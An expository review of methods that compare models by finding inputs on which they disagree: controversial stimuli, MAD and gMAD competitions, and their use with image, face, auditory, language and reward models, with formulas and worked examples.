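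This reply works for a theory of human vision, which should also explain why people see no digit in static. It is less convincing for software testing, because most images that separate two ordinary digit classifiers are not valid inputs, and a developer whose system only receives scanned forms may have little reason to care about them.

The choice of models also affects the result. Six of the nine digit models are discriminative, which gives 15 pairs of discriminative models and 300 of the 720 controversial images. Many of these images looked like nothing to people, so a model that detects no digit in them scores better. Adding three more discriminative models would have raised the share of images from such pairs from 42% to 55%. Each model was also a single trained network, and another network trained the same way might behave differently. Golan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest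 testing several trained networks per model, much as an experimenter tests several people.

The search stops at a local optimum, so it may also miss the most informative images. To test how much the starting point mattered, the researchers started some searches from real 3s, 7s and 8s instead of noise. ABS was still the most human-like model. But for pairs of ordinary discriminative networks, the finished images still looked like the digit they started from, because tiny changes were enough to make those networks disagree.

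Golan and colleagues recommend starting from noise for this reason. Anything recognizable in the finished image must then come from one of the models. If people judged DeepXplore's altered images, by contrast, they would often recognize the seed, and so would tend to agree with whichever model had kept the seed's class. Starting from noise also makes failures of the search visible, because a model with unhelpful gradients never reaches high confidence and so cannot be mistaken for a robust one.

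The number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes need 90 images per pair of models, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 999,000. The researchers suggest using only a sample of the class pairs.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

Scientists who want to decide between theories have long looked for experiments on which the theories make different predictions. Golan and colleagues connect their method to this field, known as optimal experimental design, and cite a measure of information that Lindley published in 1956. Let $M$ stand for the model that is right and $r$ for a person's response to image $x$. The best image is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about $M$:

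$$\text{gain}(x) = H(M) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(M \mid r, x)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose two models are equally likely to be right, which is one bit of uncertainty. If both predict that a person will answer "7" with probability 0.95, the response removes none of that uncertainty. If one predicts "7" with probability 0.95 and the other predicts "3" with the same probability, the expected gain is 0.71 bits. If the probabilities are 0.6 instead, the gain falls to 0.03 bits. The confident disagreement is about 25 times as informative as the hesitant one, so a search for controversial images should continue after the models' answers first differ.

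The researchers did not use this formula because applying it to complex networks requires strong assumptions. The formula also assumes that one of the candidate models is right, and the noise ceiling suggests that none was. They describe their score as a simple substitute and, crudely speaking, a generalization of maximum differentiation, an older method that compares models on the inputs where their responses differ most.

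### Faces

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) came closer to the ideal in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They compared six networks as models of how different two faces look to people. All six used the VGG-16 design, but their training differed. One learned to recognize objects, two to identify faces, two to compress and rebuild images of faces, and one to work out the settings of the graphics program that had drawn a face, a task called inverse rendering.

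Their method scores a whole set of faces, $\xi$, instead of a single image:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_m p(m)\, f\Big(\psi_{m,m} - \max_{m' \neq m} \psi_{m,m'}\Big), \qquad f(x) = -e^{-10x}$$

Each model $m$ in turn supplies simulated human responses, and $p(m)$ is the prior probability that it is the best model. $\psi_{m,m'}$ measures how well model $m'$ predicts those responses. For $\psi_{m,m}$, the predictions come from a second copy of $m$ trained from different random weights. The bracket is therefore the right model's lead over its best rival. The function $f$ heavily penalizes cases where a rival predicts better than the right model. Raising the lead from −0.1 to 0.2 improves $f$ by 2.58, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 0.13, so the search concentrates on models that are still easy to confuse.

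Ninety people, 30 for each of three sets of faces, arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. No network was significantly better than all the others on randomly chosen faces or on faces spaced evenly from identical to very different. On controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network beat the other five, and it did so again on a second controversial set.

Golan and colleagues caution that controversial faces act as a "magnifying glass" for differences between models, so a score on them can rank models but doesn't measure how good a model is in general. They also note that the winning model had an advantage because the faces came from the same graphics program it had learned to invert.

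That second caution proved important. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 864 people and added two kinds of faces: computer-drawn faces seen from different angles and photorealistic faces from an image generator. It used both random and controversial pairs of each kind.

On frontal computer-drawn faces, random pairs again showed no significant differences between the six networks, but on controversial pairs, four networks did better than the other two. On faces seen from different angles, the inverse-rendering network and an autoencoder trained on photographs did best. On photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people in photographs did best on random pairs, and on controversial pairs it and the object-recognition network beat the other four.

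The best model therefore depends on the kind of face. Across all conditions, the inverse-rendering network was statistically tied with the two networks trained on photographs, one for face identification and one for object recognition. Within each kind of face, controversial pairs mostly enlarged differences between models that were already slightly visible with random pairs. For faces seen from different angles, for example, the inverse-rendering network's lead over the weakest autoencoder grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on the study's scale of transformed correlations. But searching for controversial images cannot make up for a narrow choice of image generator.

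Guo and colleagues trained three copies of each network, which partly addresses the objection about single copies. But they used only one architecture, and all six networks remained below the noise ceiling.

### Sounds and brain activity

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with recordings of the brain. Many experiments have found that networks of quite different designs predict the activity of a visual area about equally well, as the title of *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* states. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that models with the same architecture and training data still tend to predict about equally well. That paper looks for differences without new images, by limiting how many of a model's neurons may contribute to a prediction.

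Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, made new sounds instead. They compared two networks that recognize spoken words, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used each network to predict scanner recordings of activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. For natural sounds, the networks' predictions were almost the same, so the recordings could not show which network predicted better.

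A scanner measures thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, and no one could design a separate sound for each. Skrill and colleagues therefore searched for one set of sounds, $S$, that would separate the networks in all of them, by making this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(S) = \sum_i \Big( \text{cov}_i(S)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \big[\text{var}_{i,m}(S) - V_i\big]^2 \Big)$$

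For voxel $i$, $\text{cov}_i$ is the covariance between the two networks' predictions over the sounds. When it is zero, one network's predictions no longer rise and fall with the other's. The second part pushes the variance of each network $m$'s predictions toward a target $V_i$, set at five times the variance for natural sounds, so that the brain's responses stand out from the scanner's noise. Unlike the score for digits, this one does not require the models to give opposite answers to any single sound.

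The resulting sounds included speech-like tones and clouds of noise. These sounds lowered the correlation between the two networks' predictions in nearly every voxel when tested on data from 20 people that the search had not used. The researchers then scanned six new people. The network with adversarial training predicted their responses slightly better for the controversial sounds than for natural ones, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to almost zero.

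This agrees with the photograph experiment, where adversarial training roughly doubled the scores on controversial images. Both results may have the same cause. A search can easily change an ordinary network's output through details that people hardly notice, without a matching change in the brain's response. But the hearing experiment compared only two versions of one network, so it is stronger evidence for adversarial training than for this network as a model of hearing.

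## Maximum differentiation: comparing models on few labelled images

Maximum differentiation compares models on the inputs where their responses differ most, so people need to judge only a few inputs. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed it in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* for models that predict a quantity people can perceive, such as how good a compressed photograph looks. These models output a score instead of a class, and two models may use different scales, so they can give the same image different scores without disagreeing about it. The method therefore looks for a pair of images that one model scores the same and the other scores as differently as possible. Anyone who looks at the two images can tell which model is closer to the truth.

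The usual alternative is to have people rate many images and check which model predicts the ratings better. One set made for this purpose has 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, and 20 to 25 people rated each image. Wang and Simoncelli argue that even thousands of images cover very little of the space of possible images.

### Four images from one

The method starts from one image and makes four others. Two keep the first model's score the same, while one raises the second model's score as far as possible and the other lowers it as far as possible. For the other two, the method swaps the models' roles.

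Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model measures contrast as the square's brightness minus the background's, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 20 and a square of 40.

| Image | Background | Square | Difference model | Ratio model |
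|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Same difference, highest ratio | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Same difference, lowest ratio | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Same ratio, highest difference | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Same ratio, lowest difference | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

If people see much more contrast in the second image than in the third, the difference model is wrong, because it gives both the same score. If the last two images look equally strong in contrast, the ratio model passes its test. Both models can also fail.

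### The projected gradient step

For photographs, no simple formula gives the four images, so the search follows gradients. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the model whose score should stay the same, and $g_2$ the gradient of the model whose score should change. The search removes from $g_2$ its component along $g_1$:

$$g = g_2 - \frac{g_2 \cdot g_1}{g_1 \cdot g_1}\, g_1$$

It then adds a multiple of $g$ to the image to raise the second score, or subtracts it to lower that score.

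In the contrast example, the difference model has gradient $(-1, 1)$ everywhere, and the ratio model has gradient $(-0.1, 0.05)$ at the starting point. Their product $g_2 \cdot g_1$ is 0.15 and $g_1 \cdot g_1$ is 2, so

$$g = (-0.1,\ 0.05) - 0.075\,(-1,\ 1) = (-0.025,\ -0.025)$$

This step darkens the background and the square equally, so the difference stays at 20 and the ratio rises. With a step size of 400, the search goes straight from $(20, 40)$ to $(10, 30)$, the second row of the table.

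Images with the same score usually lie on a curved surface, so a straight step moves the image off it. For instance, if a model scores images by their distance from the original, a sideways step of 0.8 from a point 5 units away ends 5.06 units away. After each step, the algorithm therefore moves the image along the first model's gradient until its score returns to the starting value, a correction that DeepXplore does not make.

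### Two measures of image quality

Wang and Simoncelli used the method to compare two measures of how much a distorted image differs from its original. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, $x$ and $y$, and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

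Here $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the windows, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. For a window with a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, brightening every pixel by 10 gives an MSE of 100 and an SSIM of 0.995. Adding random noise with the same MSE lowers SSIM to about 0.72.

Wang and Simoncelli added ten levels of noise to each of ten photographs and made two pairs of images from each result, for 200 pairs in all. Five people saw every pair twice and chose the better image each time. At low noise levels they could only guess. At medium and high levels they easily told apart images with equal MSE, but had much more trouble with images of equal SSIM. At the highest levels they also disagreed with each other about the equal-SSIM pairs. Wang and Simoncelli conclude that SSIM is the better model.

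Both had helped develop SSIM, and one of them was among the five judges. But the larger set of rated images had also favoured SSIM, so the result is not surprising.

If people see a clear difference between two images that a model scores the same, the model is wrong, however the search found them. If they see no difference, the model may still be wrong, because the search can stop at a local optimum and miss a pair that people could tell apart.

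Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, ran the same competition between two newer measures. LPIPS compares images using the features of a trained neural network, and their own measure, LASI, needs no training. Each measure exposed failures in the other, so neither won. Severo and colleagues suggest combining the two. They published example images but no count of human choices.

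### Many models at once

Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, extended the method to any number of models. They also stopped synthesizing images, because many models have no usable gradient and synthesized images may look highly unnatural. Their version selects pairs from a large pool of existing images:

1. Run every model on every image in the pool.
2. Choose one model as the defender and sort the images into bands that it scores about the same.
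3. Let every other model attack. From each band, the attacker takes the image it scores highest and the one it scores lowest.
4. Repeat with each model as the defender.
5. Show the pairs to people and ask which image is better, and by how much.

Ma and colleagues compared 16 models of image quality on 99,624 images, made up of 4,744 photographs and versions of them with compression, noise or blur. With six bands for each of the 16 × 15 ordered pairs of models, this gave 1,440 pairs of images, which 31 people judged.

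Two numbers summarize each attack. Let $\bar{q}_{ijk}$ be people's average preference, from −1 to 1, for the image that attacker $i$ scored higher in band $k$ of defender $j$, and let $w_{jk}$ be the number of images in that band. The attacker's aggressiveness and the defender's resistance are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_{jk}\,\bar{q}_{ijk}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}, \qquad r_{ji} = \frac{\sum_k w_{jk}\,(1-|\bar{q}_{ijk}|)}{\sum_k w_{jk}}$$

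If people clearly prefer the image that the attacker scored lower, both models lose, because the attacker ranked the images in the wrong order and the defender missed a difference that people could see.

To turn these pairwise results into a ranking, Ma and colleagues give each model $i$ a score $\mu_i$. They choose the scores, which must add up to 0, to maximize

$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\log \Phi(\mu_i - \mu_j)$$

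where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. They rank resistance in the same way.

A smaller competition compared four models that predict how beautiful a photograph looks, using 36 pairs chosen from more than 170,000 photographs. The network Jin16 ranked first in aggressiveness. It scored 0.578 against another network, Kong16, which scored 0.299 in return. For these two alone, the best fit makes $\Phi(\mu_1-\mu_2)$ equal to 0.578/(0.578 + 0.299), or 0.66, so $\mu_1-\mu_2$ is 0.41. Fitting all four models together widens this gap to 0.48. Kong16 came second in aggressiveness but last in resistance, although the bottom three models were close. A model can predict most images well, and so expose errors in other models, but still have a weakness that they can expose.

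In the main competition, models with access to the original image generally did better than those without it. MS-SSIM, which applies SSIM at several scales, won. Models trained on small sets of rated images generally did badly, although they had done very well on such sets before. Ma and colleagues suspect that these models had overfitted.

### Eleven image classifiers

A classifier outputs a class rather than a number, so a tester cannot raise one classifier's output while holding another's constant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) adapted the method in *I Am Going MAD* by searching for photographs that two classifiers assign to very different classes, and renamed it the maximum discrepancy competition.

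They measure the difference with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, with "dog" below "canine", for example. The distance between two classes is the sum of the weights along the shortest path $P$ between them:

$$d = \sum_{e \in P} w(e), \qquad w(e) \propto 2^{-l}$$

Here $l$ is the depth of the upper end of link $e$, so links near the top of the hierarchy count most. If two classes each lie two links below a shared ancestor at depth 3, their distance is proportional to 2 × (1/8 + 1/16), or 0.375. If the ancestor were at depth 8, the distance would be 1/32 as large. In the paper's example, a fountain is about 23 times as far from a church as a drake is from an American coot, another water bird.

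The pool contained 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr for 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each pair of classifiers, Wang and colleagues kept the 30 photographs with the largest distance. Eleven classifiers form 55 pairs, so people had to label 1,650 photographs. Adding a twelfth classifier would mean labelling only 330 more.

Both classifiers also had to assign a probability of at least 0.8 to their predicted classes. This excluded photographs close to a decision boundary, where an error reveals less about what a classifier has learned. To avoid repetition, the researchers kept at most three photographs with the same predicted class.

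Five graduate students judged whether each photograph showed what the first classifier named and whether it showed what the second one named. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photographs, both were right on 32.9%, and neither was right on 13.6%. Both can be right if a photograph shows two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. The distance measure favours such photographs because answers that name unrelated objects are far apart.

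To rank the classifiers, let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of classifier $i$ on the photographs chosen for its comparison with $j$. The score $r_i$ then satisfies

$$r_i \propto \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ji}}\, r_j$$

If two classifiers label 18 and 9 of 30 photographs correctly, their scores are 2/3 and 1/3. With more classifiers, doing well against a high-scoring rival raises a classifier's score more than doing well against a low-scoring one.

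| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank in competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.44% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48% | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74% | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.51% | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.30% | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.85% | 6 | 6 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.40% | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101 | 78.19% | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36% | 10 | 9 |
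| ResNet34 | 73.31% | 11 | 11 |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87 when calculated from this table, while the paper gives 0.89. PNASNet's rank changes the most, falling from third to seventh. VGG16BN finished ahead of ResNet101, although ResNet101 is four percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues suggest that networks of the VGG type may do better on hard photographs, but they tested only one trained copy of each network, which is too little evidence for a claim about designs. The distance measure may also explain some of the changes. ImageNet accuracy counts every wrong class equally, but the competition rarely selects a photograph because two classifiers named different breeds of dog, so a network that is very good at telling breeds apart gains little from that skill.

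### Selecting images or synthesizing them

A photograph from a pool is usually a valid input, so a failure on it is more likely to matter in practice. Selecting images from a pool also works without gradients. Checking every image finds the largest disagreement in the pool, whereas a gradient search may stop at a local optimum.

Real photographs still need some checking. Wang and colleagues removed images that were not natural photographs and replaced any that more than three of the five students found hard to label.

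The main drawback is that selection can find only images already in the pool, so it can miss rare conditions, just as an ordinary test set can. Enlarging the pool helps and requires no extra labelling, because the number of selected images depends only on the number of models and on $k$. Synthesis isn't limited to a pool, but the images it produces may look like nothing a camera would record.

Selection is also less exact for models that output a score. Few images in a pool have exactly the same score, so Ma and colleagues treated scores within the same band as equal, with each band as wide as one standard deviation of people's ratings in an earlier dataset. The defender may correctly score one image in a band slightly higher than the other, but any difference people see between the two still counts against the defender.

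### Segmentation and retraining

Selecting images saves the most work when labels are slow to make. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and outlining an object by hand can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. In *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared ten segmentation methods on images selected this way. They added conditions to make the selected failures more varied, and found weaknesses in even the strongest method.

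The selected failures can also serve as training data. In *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Wang and Ma (2020) did this with a network that rates an image without access to the original. They used gMAD to compare it with nine models that do use the original, had people rate the selected images, trained the network further on those ratings, and repeated the process. To preserve what the network had already learned, they mixed in images from earlier datasets.

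A pair of images is most useful for training the network when the network confidently rates the worse image higher. If the network scores both images the same and people agree, the pair adds little.

After several rounds, the network beat all nine rivals in the competition and still did well on the earlier datasets. Wang and Ma removed the rated images from the pool after each round, so the final test used new images. But these came from the same pool, and Wang and Ma used the same nine rivals to help select them, so the network may still have weaknesses that comparisons with those nine could not reveal.

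The synthesis version is also still used, and plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage* is a software tutorial for it. The most recent work, *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), applies selection to language. It describes a competition between models that score language models' answers.

### How far to trust the rankings

Like the tests with controversial faces, a competition ranks models but does not measure how good they are. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 30 of 168,000 photographs, and one is right on 20 of them and the other on 10. Their competition scores would be 2/3 and 1/3, although their accuracies on the whole pool would differ by only 0.006 percentage points.

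The samples are also small. If a classifier is right on 60% of 30 photographs, the margin of error is about 18 points. Combining ten comparisons per classifier reduces the error, and Wang and colleagues report that the ranking hardly changes once $k$ exceeds 15. But the photographs used for a smaller $k$ are among the 30 used for the final ranking, so the two rankings are bound to be similar. Repeating the comparison with a second pool of photographs would be a better test of whether the ranking is stable.

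Ma and colleagues also tested their 16 models of image quality on a second pool, 866 distorted images that people had already rated. On this pool, the competition's rankings nearly matched the ordinary ranking by prediction error, with correlations of 0.95 for aggressiveness and 0.94 for resistance. Their correlations with the competition's rankings from the large pool were only 0.62 and 0.73. Changing the images therefore affected the rankings more than replacing the competition with an ordinary test.

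A ranking can also depend on which models are included. Ma and colleagues compared three models that predict how satisfied viewers are with streamed video. The method selected 18 pairs from almost 38 million possible clips, and 30 people judged them. The next table gives each attacker's aggressiveness against each defender.

| Attacker | Against Liu12 | Against Yin15 | Against SQI |
|---|---|---|---|
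| Liu12 | – | 0.000 | 0.687 |
| Yin15 | 0.430 | – | 0.077 |
| SQI | 0.566 | 0.777 | – |

Liu12 did better than SQI, SQI did better than Yin15, and Yin15 did better than Liu12. The resistance figures give the same result for each pair. SQI ranked first overall because it beat Yin15 by so much. Without Yin15, the same formula would have ranked Liu12 above SQI. Each figure comes from only three pairs of clips, so Liu12's small lead over SQI may be due to chance.

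Like other comparisons between models, a competition also misses shared errors. Wang and colleagues mention ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that other researchers collected because classifiers get them wrong. VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of them (42%), and a competition between the two would select none of these. Such errors would lower both networks' accuracy on an ordinary labelled test set, which is one reason to use the competition alongside accuracy tests, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

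## Finding disagreements among language models

A language model takes a piece of text, called a prompt, and continues or answers it. The gradient search used on images does not carry over directly to language models because text is discrete. A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a word with another word. A tester who has the model's weights can still compute a gradient with respect to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. But a step along that gradient usually ends at a point that matches no word, so the tester can only use the gradient to pick replacements to try. Outside testers cannot compute this gradient for many of the strongest models, because only the companies that own them have the weights.

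It is also harder to tell whether two models disagree. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different words. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that even a single model can word its answer differently when only the software that runs it changes. Methods for language models therefore select or generate whole prompts, and most need a way to measure differences in meaning.

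### Controversial sentence pairs

An early study avoided the problem of meaning by comparing probabilities. A language model can assign a probability to any string of words, so two models can disagree about which of two sentences is more likely to occur. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) built pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed and asked people to choose the more likely sentence. They compared nine models: two tables of how often short word sequences occur (2-gram and 3-gram), two recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and five transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2), the design behind today's language models. All nine are far weaker than current models, so their ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

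One hundred native English speakers judged which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly gave the higher probability to the same sentence, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than another. The researchers then searched existing text for pairs in which two models each gave a high probability to a different sentence. In one pair, GPT-2 gave the higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" and ELECTRA to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

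Vernon Roche is a character in a series of video games, so GPT-2 may not have been wrong about what people write online. The human answers show which model is more like a person, not which sentence is more common. People also agreed less about these pairs. At least nine out of ten made the same choice on 36.6% of them, compared with 52.2% of the random pairs.

The researchers also wrote new sentences by search. Starting from a natural sentence $n$, they looked for a sentence $s$ that one model finds as improbable as possible while the other finds it at least as probable as $n$:

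$$\min_s\, \log p(s \mid m_{\text{reject}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(s \mid m_{\text{accept}}) \geq \log p(n \mid m_{\text{accept}})$$

The search picks one of the eight positions and looks through a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that lowers the first model's probability most without breaking the constraint. It then moves to another position and stops after eight failed attempts in a row. Swapping the models' roles gives a second sentence. The search against GPT-2 turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", and the search against ELECTRA turned it into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

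For the four simplest models, the researchers computed the probability of all 29,157 candidates at every step. This was too slow for the transformers, so the researchers used shortcuts, such as trying only words to which GPT-2 assigned a fairly high probability at that position.

On pairs of synthetic sentences, the 2-gram and 3-gram models and one recurrent network predicted people's choices worse than chance. GPT-2 was the only model not significantly below the noise ceiling. Across all trials, GPT-2 again predicted people's choices best, followed by RoBERTa, but both fell below the ceiling.

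The search altered natural sentences so that a model rated the altered version at least as probable as the original. When people compared the two, they mostly preferred the original, and this was true for all nine models. Even a weak model could help expose this failure in a strong one, but the search cannot find nonsense that both models accept.

### A discrepancy competition for chat models

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adapts the competition between image classifiers to chat models. It compares the models' answers directly, because the answers are long and some models' word probabilities are unavailable. For each of four skills (scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding), a language model repeatedly rewrote 3,000 prompts to produce 30,000 new ones. Eight models answered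 all the new prompts.

To measure how similar two answers are, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity $M$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists. For models $f_i$ and $f_j$, the method picks prompts one at a time by minimizing

$$M\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big) + \lambda\, M(x, I)$$

where $I$ is the set of prompts already chosen. The second term favours prompts unlike the earlier ones. Without it, four of the ten prompts selected for writing were about poetry.

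Eight models form 28 pairs, so ten prompts per pair gave 280 comparisons for each skill. Thirteen postgraduate students chose the better answer or declared a tie. Feng and colleagues turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess players use. After each comparison, model $i$'s rating changes by

$$\eta\left(w - \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/\tau}}\right)$$

where $w$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the ratings before the comparison, and $\eta$ and $\tau$ are constants. The fraction is the expected result. Against an equally rated model it is 0.5, so a win adds $\eta/2$, while a win against a much weaker model adds almost nothing.

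The overall ranking put GPT-4-Turbo first and Gemini-Pro second. It agreed closely with the February 2024 ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where large numbers of users vote between two models' answers. The first five places were identical, and the rank correlation calculated from the published positions is 0.93. The eight models differed widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge, also had a correlation of 0.90 with the competition's ranking.

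Comparing with other ways of choosing prompts is more informative. For mathematical reasoning, Feng and colleagues ranked seven models by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and treated this as the true ranking. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from their published rankings. KL divergence and cross-entropy are measures based on the probabilities that models give to words.

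| How prompts were chosen | Correlation with the GSM8K order | Elo gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar answers | 0.96 | 355 |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 79 |
| Random | 0.79 | 81 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.68 | 71 |

The selected prompts separated the models far more clearly than random ones did. With only seven models, a few swapped places in the ranking can change the correlation a lot. Feng and colleagues describe the result as needing just ten samples, meaning ten for each of the 21 pairs of models, or 210 human comparisons in total.

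Low similarity is also a poor sign of error. Two solutions to the same math problem that follow the same steps but end in 42 and 43 are very similar, although at least one is wrong, while two good short stories can be very different. Most of the prompts selected for writing were open-ended like this, and people tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked first in writing, averaged 454.8 words, and ChatGLM3-6B, which ranked last, averaged 221.2. On such prompts the competition measures which answer people prefer, and neither answer has to be wrong.

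### Models that score answers

Reward models, which developers use to train language models, avoid the problem of wording because they output a number for each answer. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* describes a competition among ten of them. After rescaling each model's scores to lie between 0 and 1, the method looks for a prompt and two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that maximize

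$$\Big|\big[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)\big] - \big[s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

If model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3 and model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.6 and −0.3, and the discrepancy is the difference between them, 0.9. The experiment used 1,000 prompts with five answers each and kept ten cases per pair of reward models, or 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged which answer was better.

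The top reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it had done much better on RewardBench 2, an ordinary labelled test. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average over such cases must be 50%, however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. A rate of 24.9% therefore does not mean that the model is usually wrong. A reward model may also have scored higher by making the same mistakes as the judge, Claude.

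### Finding the kinds of prompt that separate models

A list of single disagreements leaves the tester to work out what they have in common. Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, look for whole groups of prompts on which two models behave differently. Their method describes each prompt and answer together and treats two such records as similar only if both parts are similar:

$$k\big([t,x],[t',x']\big) = k_T(t,t')\; k_X(x,x')$$

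Here $t$ and $t'$ are prompts, and $x$ and $x'$ are answers. If two prompts have a similarity of 0.9 but their answers only 0.2, the records have a similarity of 0.18. For each model, the method summarizes all the records in a matrix, $C_A$ or $C_B$, and computes

$$\Lambda = C_A - \eta\, C_B$$

where $\eta$ is a weight. The directions in which $\Lambda$ is largest, its leading eigenvectors, correspond to combinations of prompt and answer that are much more common for model A than for model B. With 512 features each for prompts and answers, the matrices would have 262,144 rows, so the researchers compress the features with a random projection first.

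They applied this to Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on factual questions. One group of questions was about who played a part in a film or television series. Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" to all four published examples, while Gemma named a different person each time. Another group was about American presidents, and Qwen answered "Franklin D. Roosevelt" to three of the four examples. Gemma was right on two of the eight questions, and both models were wrong on the other six. A vote between the two would have been useless, but the grouping suggests a common cause, since Qwen seems to fall back on a stock name for each kind of question.

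Other recent methods have a language model describe the differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model compares two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. The method then groups similar differences and summarizes each group in a sentence. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds a statistical test. A language model is given typically 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, which the test then checks on different prompts. The test matters because a language model asked for a difference will usually supply one, even if it arose by chance. A confirmed difference may still be only stylistic, so someone has to decide whether it is a fault.

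These methods are closer to selecting photographs from a pool than to DeepXplore's search because, like the competitions, they do not adjust prompts step by step to make two models disagree.

### Disagreement as a test of written rules

Some developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Researchers can use it to judge disagreements on questions that have no factual answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used OpenAI's specification to check whether disagreement indicates a fault, either in the models or in the specification.

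They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. They also generated versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one side. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting guaranteeing, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50%.

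Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. A language model then placed each answer on the scale, which measures the position an answer takes and not its wording. The disagreement among a set of models $M$ on request $x$ is

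$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$ and STD is the standard deviation. If five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 on one value and nearly the same as each other on the second, $D$ is about 2.3. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to differ by 3 points.

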